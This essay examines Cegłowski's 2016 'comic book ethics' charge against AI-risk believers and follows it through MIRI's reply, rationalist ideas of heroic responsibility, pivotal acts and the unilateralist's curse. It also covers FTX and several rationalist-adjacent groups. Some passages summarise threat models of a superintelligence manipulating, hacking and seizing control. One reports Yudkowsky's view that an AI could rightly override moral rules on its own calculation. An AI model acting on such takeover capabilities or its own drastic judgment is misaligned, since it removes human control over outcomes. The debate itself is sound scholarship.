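# Cegłowski's "comic book ethics" argument: the charge that people worried about AI cast themselves as heroes saving the world

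## The 2016 talk, the charge of comic-book ethics and MIRI's reply

The comic-book ethics argument is a criticism of people who fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. According to the argument, this fear leads them to see themselves as heroes on whom the world's survival depends, and they judge and behave worse as a result. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made the argument in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia, on 29 October 2016. He published a written version, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), on his site, Idle Words.

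Cegłowski moved from Poland to the United States at age six and runs Pinboard, a small paid bookmarking service. Between 2013 and 2017 he gave a series of talks attacking the technology industry, often over advertising and surveillance. His talk in Zagreb attacked *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom argued that one could emerge quickly, as a machine improved its own design, and that it might well wipe out humanity in pursuit of its goals unless its makers had chosen those goals with great care. The possibility that very capable AI systems cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is usually called AI risk. Bostrom said in *Letter from Utopia* that he had wanted, among other things, to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research would be arguably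 the most important event in human history.

Much of the early work on AI risk came out of two overlapping movements. The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings and the forum LessWrong, and has worried about AI from the start. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and many of its members now work on AI risk. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, was doing technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. It has since turned towards politics. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have also written a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (mentioned in Aaronson 2026).

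### Inside and outside

Cegłowski carefully stated Bostrom's case before attacking it, breaking it into six premises: thinking minds exist; they arise from ordinary physics; many kinds of mind are possible, including much smarter ones than ours; computers can still get far smaller and faster; an electronic mind would work at electronic speed; and it would want to improve itself. Together, they imply a machine that redesigns itself repeatedly until it far surpasses its makers. Cegłowski's own version was a joke-telling robot that improves itself over a weekend and on Monday tells the researchers a joke so funny that they die laughing, as does the rest of humanity.

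Cegłowski then explained why a good argument might not be enough. For years he had driven home at night through Vermont listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists, and he had learned that he was very easy to persuade. He took his remedy from Scott Alexander, himself a well-known rationalist blogger, who had written about reading one crackpot history after another and believing each in turn. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that his own feeling of conviction was a poor guide, and he called the resulting caution "epistemic learned helplessness".

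Cegłowski then drew the distinction that organises the rest of the talk. In his example, people in robes come to the door who believe that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. The *inside view* judges their claim by the arguments for and against it, including how they know about the UFO and why it would come here. They might win every point after an hour of this. The *outside view* judges the claim by what kind of claim it is, who holds it and how similar claims have fared. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so they are probably a cult, however good their arguments.

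Cegłowski made both inside and outside arguments against AI risk. In his inside arguments, he said that nobody can define intelligence well enough to claim it can grow without limit, that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that a very intelligent being may be as idle as his old roommate, who mostly played *World of Warcraft*. He also said that the AI of the day improved by taking in more data and had nothing a machine could adjust to improve itself. That point is much weaker now, because AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. None of these objections concerns heroes. He raises that charge under the heading "The Outside Argument", which he begins by asking what kind of person you become if you sincerely believe in AI risk.

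### Fifty-nine words on heroes

The passage called "Comic Book Ethics" is three sentences and 59 words long. Cegłowski said that religious convictions about AI lead to "a comic-book ethics", in which "a few lone heroes" must save the world "through technology and clever thinking". The fate of the universe is at stake. The result is an industry full of "rich dudes who think they are Batman", although, he added, "no one wants to be Robin". (Rationalists had in fact been discussing the merits of sidekicks before he spoke.)

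In the full passage, Cegłowski mocks people for seeing themselves as Batman, but he does not mention anything they feel free to do. The more serious charge, that the belief gives people a licence for extreme action, comes from the surrounding passages in the Idle Words text.

Under "Grandiosity", Cegłowski described how believers use arithmetic to justify their actions. They count the whole future population of the galaxy, simulated minds included, and multiply that number by some small chance of affecting its fate. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion trillion future lives is worth a million billion lives in expectation, about 125,000 times the number of people now alive. By this reckoning, no ordinary cause can compete and almost any sacrifice looks small. Cegłowski called this a parlour trick by which "you can convince yourself that you need to do some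 weird stuff". He compared it with what people had heard under communism, where everyday life was always broken because the world had to be fixed first. Two months later, Boing Boing (2016) highlighted this part of the talk, including the line that AI research would matter more than malaria or starving children.

In "Megalomania", Cegłowski said that believers can use the prospect of a superintelligence taking over the world as a reason for intelligent people to take it over first. He quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who worried that the young men building AI hoped it would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society". In "Religion 2.0", he argued that the belief is hard to shift because it can give atheists the comforts of faith without their noticing. Its adherents imagine building a being with the attributes of God, feel that they must act now, and need money.

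Cegłowski thought the most harmful social effect of worrying about AI was "AI cosplay", in which people who fear a scheming superintelligence start to act like one. Bostrom had listed six things an AI would have to master to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity. Cegłowski thought Silicon Valley's believers in superintelligence were trying to master the same things. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator and now heads OpenAI. According to Cegłowski, Altman had teams reinventing cities and was doing secret political work to swing the 2016 election. Cegłowski also said he had seen rationalists call people they thought ineffective "non player characters", the video-game term for characters that no human controls.

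### The argument step by step

Cegłowski was giving an entertaining talk and never set the argument out formally. Assembled from these passages, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People who accept the case for AI risk believe that trillions of future lives depend on how AI turns out. *He argues for this*, by quoting Bostrom.
2. Anyone who multiplies stakes of that size by even a tiny probability will rank AI above every other problem, and may decide that strange or extreme acts are justified. *He argues for this*, briefly, with the arithmetic and the comparison with communism.
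3. The belief appeals to religious instincts, so evidence does little to dislodge it. *He argues for this*, by analogy only.
4. People with such a belief come to see a few clever technologists, usually including themselves, as the saviours of the world. *He asserts this.* Its whole support is the phrase "lead to" and the joke about Batman.
5. People who see themselves that way judge worse, seek power and manipulate others. *He illustrates this* with Altman and a few impressions, and *asserts* that it holds generally.
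6. If a belief does this to the people who hold it, that is a reason to doubt the belief. *He asserts this.*

Cegłowski drew two conclusions from this. The first, about conduct, is that believers of this kind are "the wrong people to be running a culture". It depends on every item in the list except the last. The second, about AI, is that there is something unpleasant about AI alarmism "that should make us hesitate to take it seriously". It depends on the last item, which is the weakest of the six.

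Cegłowski's example of the robed visitors supports his charge less than it seems to. Their beads and compound are signs of how they came by their belief, through a group that would have convinced them whether or not a UFO was coming. The hero story, by contrast, is supposed to be an effect of the belief, and a belief's effects on character are a poor guide to its truth. A man who learns that he has inherited a fortune may become insufferable, but he has still inherited it. The religious comparison does bear on how people came to believe in superintelligence. If they believe in it for comfort, their number and brilliance are weak evidence that the danger is real, but that doesn't give us a reason to think it is unreal.

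### Gray's reply for MIRI

On 13 January 2017, MIRI published a reply by Matthew Gray, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017). Gray sorted the talk into 22 numbered arguments, half of them "inside" arguments and half "outside" arguments, and replied to each. He named the point about heroes the "argument from comic book ethics" and summarized it as the claim that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously will "end up with a hero complex".

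Gray answered the charge about as briefly as Cegłowski made it. He wrote that MIRI wants a larger share of the research community to work on the problem, and that what matters is that people develop AI responsibly, "not who gets the credit". He allowed that someone who started on the problem in 2017 might end up with a hero complex. But he wrote that "with luck, in ten years" (by January 2027) "it will just feel like normal research", albeit on some particularly important problems.

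This reply concedes more than it seems to, because Gray did not deny that the belief breeds a hero complex. He treated the complex as a by-product of how few people were working on the problem and expected it to fade as more joined. That may be right about vanity, but it is less clear that a larger field would weaken the justification for extreme action. The arithmetic under "Grandiosity" comes out the same whether ten people or ten thousand are doing the work. Each person's share of the outcome shrinks as the field grows, but with stakes that high, even a small share is enormous.

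Under the heading "AI cosplay" in MIRI's reply, Gray agreed with Cegłowski about the hazards of treating people as pawns and of behaving unethically for some greater good. He doubted that people interested in making AI safe were worse in this respect than other programmers, engineers or mathematicians. Neither man offered any data, so the exchange doesn't settle that question. Gray added that the point should hardly change anyone's view of how important the research is, just as nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security by how impressed they are with the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This is a very good reply to Cegłowski's conclusion about AI. It doesn't answer his conclusion about conduct, because Szilárd's temperament would have mattered a great deal to anyone deciding whether to put him in charge of the bombs.

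Gray answered the charge of religion by saying that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. There were no results to look at for AI risk in 2017. Gray acknowledged this near the end of the reply, saying that dangers to the whole of humanity cannot be fully tested, so people have to rely heavily on abstract argument.

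The two men really part over how far one can trust such argument. Gray accepted that it counts against an idea if it looks crankish. But he held that "argument screens off evidence from authority", which means that once you have heard someone's reasons, who they are and how they look should tell you almost nothing more. If one apparent crank has no good case for UFOs landing in Greenland and another has a good case for human-level AI within a century, the second one's crankish looks stop mattering. (He also thought that the looks were fine, and listed ten well-known researchers, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among them.)

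The principle works only for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones, and Cegłowski admitted in his story about the Vermont radio show that he could not. To use invented numbers again, suppose a listener initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and skilled advocates would convince this listener 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Being convinced should then raise the estimate only to about 21%. Such a listener still has some reason to consider appearances after hearing the arguments. Gray did not address this point, which seems to me the best in Cegłowski's talk.

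Gray's deeper objection was that outside arguments are too easy to use against unusual views that happen to be correct. Norman Borlaug was the agronomist whose high-yield wheat is often credited with saving a billion people from famine. Gray wrote that if Borlaug had predicted this, everyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anybody in history could credibly say such a thing. They would have ignored whatever set him apart from a fantasist. One can reply that Gray chose Borlaug with hindsight, and that a person who dismisses everyone who promises to save a billion lives will nearly always be right. Gray's answer was that missing every "first" in this predictable way does little harm where experiments are cheap, but is "a fatal flaw" where they are expensive.

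Gray closed with five propositions and said that if he stopped believing any one of them, he would move closer to Cegłowski's view. They concern minds, machines and the economics of building them. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Because none of the five concerns how believers behave, even proving Cegłowski's charge about their conduct would not have changed Gray's position.

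### What a hero story is worth as evidence

Gray also said that a useful argument of this sort should be more likely to work when its conclusion is true than when it is false. This test is easy to apply to the hero story, as in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

Say that the chance of the danger being real is 20% before anyone considers the heroes. Real dangers to the world tend to attract people who see themselves as its saviours, so let a hero story arise in 80% of them. False alarms attract such people slightly more often, say in 90% of cases. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the danger is real, given that a hero story has arisen:

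(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.88 ≈ 18%

The estimate falls from 20% to about 18%. If hero stories still arise in 90% of false alarms, they would have to arise in only about 19% of real dangers to bring the estimate down to 5%, and it is hard to see why four in five real dangers would produce none. The opening of Cegłowski's own talk suggests that real dangers can easily produce such stories. He began with the physicists at Los Alamos who had to work out in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, a concern he called legitimate. A few clever technical people had the fate of the world in their hands. The bomb turned out not to pose that danger, but their situation would have looked just as much like a comic book if it had.

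A defender of Cegłowski could say that the hero story is only one of several signs, along with urgency, appeals for money and giant numbers. Five independent signs of the same strength would lower the estimate from 20% to about 12%, but these signs are not independent. Anyone who believes that everything is at stake will feel urgency, ask for money and quote large numbers, so counting each sign separately counts one belief several times. The record of failed prophecies is a better outside argument, and Gray granted that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon have been wrong. But that record belongs in the starting figure, so someone who gives it a lot of weight should begin well below 20%, and the hero story will then barely change their estimate.

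The calculation does not account for how believers behave. To find out whether people who think the world depends on them judge badly and excuse too much in themselves, one would have to look at what such people do. The answer would matter more if the danger were real, because their mistakes would then do more harm.

### The talk in 2026

Cegłowski does not appear to have changed his mind. The Idle Words text had no update or afterword as of July 2026, and his later writing is mostly about other subjects, such as the Hong Kong protests and plans to land people on Mars.

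Readers still return to the talk. On 1 June 2026 thoughtpeddler (2026) reposted it on the programmers' forum Hacker News under the title *Superintelligence*. Earlier threads there had drawn 580 comments in December 2016 and 248 in 2018. Someone reposted Gray's reply within days. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk on 2 June, mainly for its comparison with religion. In thoughtpeddler's thread, one commenter quoted the lines about Altman and the coming backlash and added, "How right the author was." Another went through the talk heading by heading. On grandiosity, megalomania and comic-book ethics, this commenter agreed that believers often feel they should be in charge and that this is bad, but said it is no argument against superintelligence.

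## Heroes, sidekicks and limits in rationalist writing, 2008 to 2022

Cegłowski gave little evidence that rationalists teach people to see themselves as heroes, though their own writing contains plenty. It openly uses the hero frame, which means seeing oneself or one's group as among the few on whom humanity's survival depends. It also contains rules meant to stop people who see themselves this way from doing harm. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known examples of both.

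### Heroic responsibility

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online novel in which Harry has studied science and applies it to magic. In chapter 75 Hermione says the responsible way to deal with school bullies is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry replies that this isn't enough. He wants "heroic responsibility", which LessWrong's entry on the term defines as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it on to others.

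A pupil who reports a bully has done her ordinary duty, and if the teacher then does nothing, the teacher is to blame. Under heroic responsibility, the pupil still answers for what happens next. Harry doesn't accept the excuse that she followed the rules, that someone else was in charge, or even that she tried her best.

This idea of responsibility can be quite modest. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* quote a reader's comment that responsibility has nothing to do with fault and refers to "what you are willing to do about it". The comment comes from a discussion that Yudkowsky endorsed for its replies. Defenders on LessWrong add that telling McGonagall is a sensible first step, and that the hero then checks whether it worked. An engineer who reports a defect and checks a week later whether anyone has fixed it is doing much the same.

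But Harry also tells Hermione that following the rules doesn't mean she has done her duty. He may mean that she must do more than the rules ask, or that she may break them when the outcome matters enough. He never says which. A person who accepts no excuse for failing to prevent human extinction has a strong motive to choose the second reading. Yudkowsky reportedly doesn't endorse everything his characters say, but rationalists took up "heroic responsibility" as a serious ideal and were arguing over it as late as 2025.

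### Rules against one's own cleverness

Before he began the novel, Yudkowsky had explained why someone in Harry's position should distrust himself. He favours consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only by their results, but in October 2008 he argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that human beings should not reason that a good enough result justifies any act.

His argument starts from evolution. Power helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but people resist anyone who openly wants it for selfish ends. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *ethical injunction*, the cleanest way to seem incorruptible is to believe sincerely that you are. Evolution therefore favoured people who honestly expected to rule for everyone's good but helped themselves once in power. This is how a rebel can sincerely condemn a corrupt regime and later become just as corrupt.

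If people are disposed to think it would be noble for them to take power, they will think so whether or not it is true, which makes the thought poor evidence. Examining it more closely won't help much, because a warped judgement looks like a plain fact to the person making it. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware". He saw that a rule against seizing power "when it seems" beneficial would fail, since everyone tempted to break it would answer that in their case the benefit was real. So the rule has to forbid cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe *even when* that would be good for the tribe.

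A small calculation shows why concluding that one should break a serious moral rule is itself a sign of error. Suppose someone considers breaking such a rule 1,000 times, and breaking it really is for the best 10 times. The person recognizes 9 of these 10 but, out of bias, also sees a noble exception in a fifth of the other 990, or 198 cases. Of the 207 decisions to break the rule, 9 are right, or about 4%. If the person saw a false exception in only one in a thousand of the other cases, about 90% of the decisions to break the rule would be right. Yudkowsky accordingly limited the rule against making such exceptions to humans. He thought that a well-designed AI would have no evolved taste for power, and he would not be alarmed if one judged it right to push one person in front of a train to save five.

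Six days later he wrote about what he called *ethical injunctions*, rules against certain acts that one keeps even when there is a seemingly good argument for breaking them. The usual example is robbing a bank to give the money to charity. His second reason for having such rules was that some acts, above all self-deception, can seem beneficial for years and then fail disastrously for a reason nobody had considered.

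Yudkowsky argued that knowing all this does not make it safe to redo the sums and rob the bank if robbery still comes out ahead, because the second calculation runs on the same corrupted hardware as the first. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted laxer rules. Some had urged him to lie about AI to win support, and he was scornful of them.

This is a good answer to the arithmetic that Cegłowski would mock eight years later. Under the injunction, a believer who is persuaded by huge numbers that something terrible is necessary should treat being persuaded as the warning. But publishing an injunction on a blog doesn't show that anyone obeys it, and Yudkowsky was unwilling to make his absolute. He discussed the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a civilian ferry during the Second World War to keep heavy water from the German atomic programme. A watchman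 had found them on board and left them alone because they said they were escaping the Gestapo. They did not warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought that Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but wrote that he couldn't say a word against what the saboteurs did. Someone secretly planning to stop a dangerous AI project would see themselves in the same position, so the injunction is weakest in the case that most worries Cegłowski.

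### Wanting to be Robin

By 2014 the hero frame had appeared in training. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit close to the rationalist community, runs workshops on thinking clearly. In *The Importance of Sidekicks*, Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg (2015) described a CFAR test session about having an "aura of destiny", which she understood to mean something like seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, once you have saved the world. This is one participant's uncertain memory of one session, but a clearer example of people practising the hero frame would be hard to find.

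Dixon-Luinenburg wanted to be a nurse and found the exercise alien. A friend suggested a different model, Samwise, who loyally helps Frodo finish his quest in *The Lord of the Rings*. The resulting essay appeared on LessWrong in January 2015, 21 months before Cegłowski joked that no one wants to be Robin. Quite a few rationalists had already said they shared Dixon-Luinenburg's feeling. According to Dixon-Luinenburg, people in the community had been telling those who simply liked helping that they owed it to the world to become ambitious. The essay argued that this drove useful people away, and that good sidekicks were scarcer than heroes. The first commenter apologised for any part in making people "focus too much on the hero thing".

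Cegłowski's joke was wrong, but the essay supports the picture behind it. A sidekick needs a hero, and Dixon-Luinenburg promised to stand by a worthy one "whatever it takes". Such loyalty could make a reckless leader more dangerous, but it could also restrain one. Sarah Constantin, another member of the community, pointed out that Sam stands up to Frodo when Frodo is ruining the mission. One commenter feared that self-described heroes would exploit self-described sidekicks, and wondered why nobody had concluded that the movement should invoke heroes less often. Dixon-Luinenburg came close to an alternative without heroes when describing work in an intensive care unit, where nurses cooperate by default, even with colleagues they dislike.

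### Pivotal acts

The *pivotal act* is the closest thing in this literature to a comic-book plan. LessWrong defines the term very broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Most people learned the term from context, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post whose author first heard it discussed in 2020. In practice it usually means one group using advanced AI to take a single action that ends the danger from AI for everyone.

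Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, made the best-known case that humanity needs a hero. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because the chips that run AI (GPUs) are everywhere and the methods keep improving. If a careful developer builds only a weak, harmless AI, a careless developer can still build a strong one. He therefore argued that while very few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to prevent everyone else from building an unsafe version.

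His stock example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs" with tiny machines that hunt them down. He said he didn't advocate this and had picked it because it slightly overstates the power such an act requires. He argued that any AI powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act would itself be dangerous, so no weak, safe AI could do it. He also wrote that no known pivotal act was something people could respectably propose in public.

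Two months earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, had attacked the idea. Critch agreed that AGI could kill everyone, and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world let every project continue. But he rejected the conclusion that the first careful lab should shut down the others by force, by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running propaganda campaigns against them or threatening them. He argued that well before it had AGI, such a lab would have surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and who could then help to regulate everyone. In his view, the usual argument wrongly assumes that the technologists have to do everything themselves, which casts them as the heroes.

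Critch also argued that the *intention* does damage years before anyone acts on it. A lab that plans to attack its rivals has to hire people who can live with that plan. They will distrust outsiders, who will stop cooperating with them, and as the staff grows they will start to distrust one another. If they get a powerful tool, they will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them. Meanwhile, rivals hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. Critch did want humanity to have an emergency means of destroying the hardware of a runaway AI, but he didn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build it.

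He reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously favoured forcible pivotal acts, and many more whose jokes about them were hard to tell from serious support. He added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the idea. This is one person's count of people he had met, but it is better evidence than anything in Cegłowski's talk that seeing oneself as a hero can lead to drastic plans.

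Defenders of pivotal acts answered that Critch had listed the drawbacks of planning to act alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting every major government to agree on an effective halt in time. They said that making the subject shameful is a grave mistake if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act to survive. One sceptic had said that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender replied that you can't use a general distrust of heroics to recognise the exception. The sceptic answered that heroes can sometimes make a big difference, but that a nuclear power station, for instance, is safe mainly because of many layers of protection, with heroic firefighters as a last resort.

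The defenders are right that the comparison matters, and Critch took it up that June in a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change through separate acts. He granted that this takes more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and would involve less extreme risks. Events have moved somewhat his way. A reader who had commented on his first essay conceded about a year later that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though none had banned it. MIRI itself now looks to governments to halt such work.

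The defenders also have to address Yudkowsky's own 2008 warning. If a few people decide that they must disable the world's computers for everyone's good, they have reached the kind of conclusion he told humans to distrust. His exemption for AI doesn't cover them, because people would choose the act and give the order.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no hidden wish for power have a reason to hesitate before acting alone. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book Cegłowski attacked, explained it with Douglas and Sandberg in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The paper considers groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. If each member acts on their own estimate of the action's value, the member with the highest estimate decides for all, and that estimate is usually too high. The name comes from the "winner's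 curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and overpay.

Say that an action's true value is −1, so that nobody should take it. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Everyone acts if their own estimate is above zero, which happens when the error is greater than 1. Writing F(1) for the chance that an error is below 1, the chance that a given person acts wrongly is

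p = 1 − F(1) = 1 − 0.841 ≈ 16%

All N people hold back only if none of them makes such an error, so the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − 0.841^N

With five people this comes to about 58%, and with ten to about 82%. Everyone in the example is unselfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If corrupted hardware also raises every estimate by half a unit, the figure rises from 16% to 31% for one person and from 58% to 84% for five.

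Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They described three ways to do this.

- *Talk first.* The members share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if they don't know who the others are, or if sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.
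- *Discount your own estimate.* Each member asks what the action is probably worth given that everyone else thinks it a bad idea. If actions vary in value as widely as the estimates err, and good and bad ones are equally common, each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1. For an action worth −1, this cuts the chance that somebody acts from about 50% to 9%. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.
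- *Defer to the group in what you do, while thinking what you like.* The members can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In the five-person example, a majority would wrongly approve the action only about 3% of the time.

Biologists did something close to this in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

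The figures assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, that one person is enough to carry it out, that everybody wants the common good, and that the errors are independent. The last assumption fits a close-knit movement badly, because people who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, somebody would act wrongly 16% of the time however many of them there were, but a vote among them would go wrong just as often. A movement like this has less to fear from a lone maverick and more from a mistake that all its members share, so it needs to ask people outside.

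The main objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American decisions on Vietnam, though most of the officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They answered that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the rest, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that extra boldness did good. They also suggested counting the votes of people affected by the decision, which might have let Ellsberg go ahead. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a rationalist reply, focused on their admission that history doesn't clearly support the principle. That is a fair point about leaks and discoveries,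 where many mistakes are survivable, but a much weaker one about an act that could destroy the world if it failed.

For AI, the same arithmetic also helps the case for a pivotal act. Any one of several groups can build AGI alone, and if building it is a terrible idea, the most optimistic group will probably do it anyway. With ten developers like the people in the example, the chance that at least one builds it is 82%. This is why Yudkowsky thinks someone must stop all of them. The remedies of Bostrom and colleagues would work against reckless builders as well as reckless rescuers, but only if the builders followed them, and defenders of pivotal acts do not expect the builders to do so.

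## Cases of harm that critics connect with the hero frame, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, so critics who think the hero frame makes people dangerous have pointed to smaller harms. They cite a financial fraud, some abusive or violent groups on the edge of the rationalist community, and a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2026. To judge each case, one needs to know whether the people involved saw themselves as saviours of the world, and whether something else explains their actions just as well.

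### FTX and the 51/49 bet

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was for a time effective altruism's most famous donor. He said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and his foundation funded work on AI risk. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay because it had secretly passed billions of dollars to his trading firm, Alameda Research. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

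Eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet in a podcast interview, with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. After quibbling about the details, Bankman-Fried accepted and agreed to keep playing, double or nothing. Cowen objected that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world out of existence. Bankman-Fried replied that he might end up with an enormously valuable world instead.

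Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds:

expected value = 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times the start

chance that anything survives = 0.51^10 ≈ 0.12%

All of that expected value comes from a chance of about one in 840 that the world ends up 1,024 times as valuable as before. Otherwise nothing is left. A gambler who wanted their money to grow over the long run would stake only about 2% of it each time at the same odds.

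A person can reason like Bankman-Fried without feeling heroic, simply by thinking that a world twice as good counts for twice as much and caring only about the average over all outcomes. This reasoning sometimes makes sense for a donor's own money. If a charity can use a second million dollars about as well as the first, a donor may choose a risky investment with a high average return, because other donors can still give if the investment fails. But nobody can make up the loss when the whole world is at stake, so a man who believed that humanity's survival rested on him had a special reason to refuse Cowen's bet.

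The hero frame may also have made ordinary rules look petty. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarian ethics. Yudkowsky had defended such ethical injunctions in 2008, and taking customers' money partly to fund good causes is close to robbing a bank for charity. But many people commit fraud without any theory of ethics. Bankman-Fried also spent heavily on property, politics and advertising, and days after the collapse he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a game people play to be liked. If so, he is a poor example of someone who sincerely saw himself as a hero.

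Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run effective altruism's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned against this style of thinking in September 2022, two months before FTX failed. He wrote on the movement's forum that maximizing anything is perilous. He argued that maximizing one thing means sacrificing everything else for it, which is safe only for someone sure of having picked the right thing, and that effective altruists could neither define nor measure the good they wanted to maximize. Karnofsky thought that most of them avoided trouble because they were moderate people with mixed values, and he wanted them to stay that way. His warning is about maximizing, though, so it applies equally to someone who maximizes quietly and wants no credit.

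### The "superhero complex"

The criticism closest to Cegłowski's came in a New Statesman essay (2023), published in the week of Bankman-Fried's conviction. That same week, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the Allies broke the Enigma code. According to the essay, the men confronting AI wanted to play superhero, and many "geeky men" acquire a "superhero complex" because they crave recognition they can't get in real life.

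Its examples vary a good deal in quality. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, owned a collection of lightsabers, and he talked more about AI risk as his poll ratings fell. A struggling politician's search for a popular cause is enough to explain that, without a hero complex. Elon Musk had welcomed comparisons with Iron Man and had a ten-second part in one of the films. Bostrom had written a poem about life at his Oxford institute, in which the scholar is a "tweedy don" by day and "at dark a superhero", with "cape a-fluttering". Those lines read like a joke at the scholars' own expense, though people joke about things they half believe. The last example is Bankman-Fried, who on this account thought he might win back his losses with more of his customers' money and go on saving the world.

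The *New Statesman* mostly complains that worry about extinction has drawn attention away from automation and biased algorithms, and has drawn effective altruists away from famine and infectious disease. Whether that is a harm depends on how big the danger from AI is. If the danger is real, the attention was well spent, whatever Sunak's motives were.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, use the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue, in a related charge, that a small, self-appointed elite within the cluster is deciding humanity's future for everyone else. In a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres adds that almost everyone in the cluster either wants "posthuman" successors to replace our species or doesn't much mind whether our species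 survives their arrival. If so, they would be poorly suited to the role of humanity's rescuers.

### Leverage Research, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, provides much better evidence. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been close to troubled groups around the movement, some of them exes or former clients. They might not have talked to an outsider. The article concentrates on three groups.

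Leverage Research was an independent organisation with a grand theory of psychology. Its researchers lived together, dated one another and held "debugging" sessions that could last many hours. They came to think that harmful mental processes could pass from one person to another, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time many began to take the occult seriously, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

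Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill. Former members described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that no amount of their time, money or care was therefore too much to spend on him. One reader of Dixon-Luinenburg's essay on sidekicks had feared this kind of exploitation.

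The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists named after a blogger called Ziz, are linked to six violent deaths. One of the dead is David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent who was shot after a traffic stop in Vermont in January 2025. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car, and she could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that the case was still awaiting trial in September 2026, when the judge complained that the exchange of evidence was too slow and set another hearing for 23 November.

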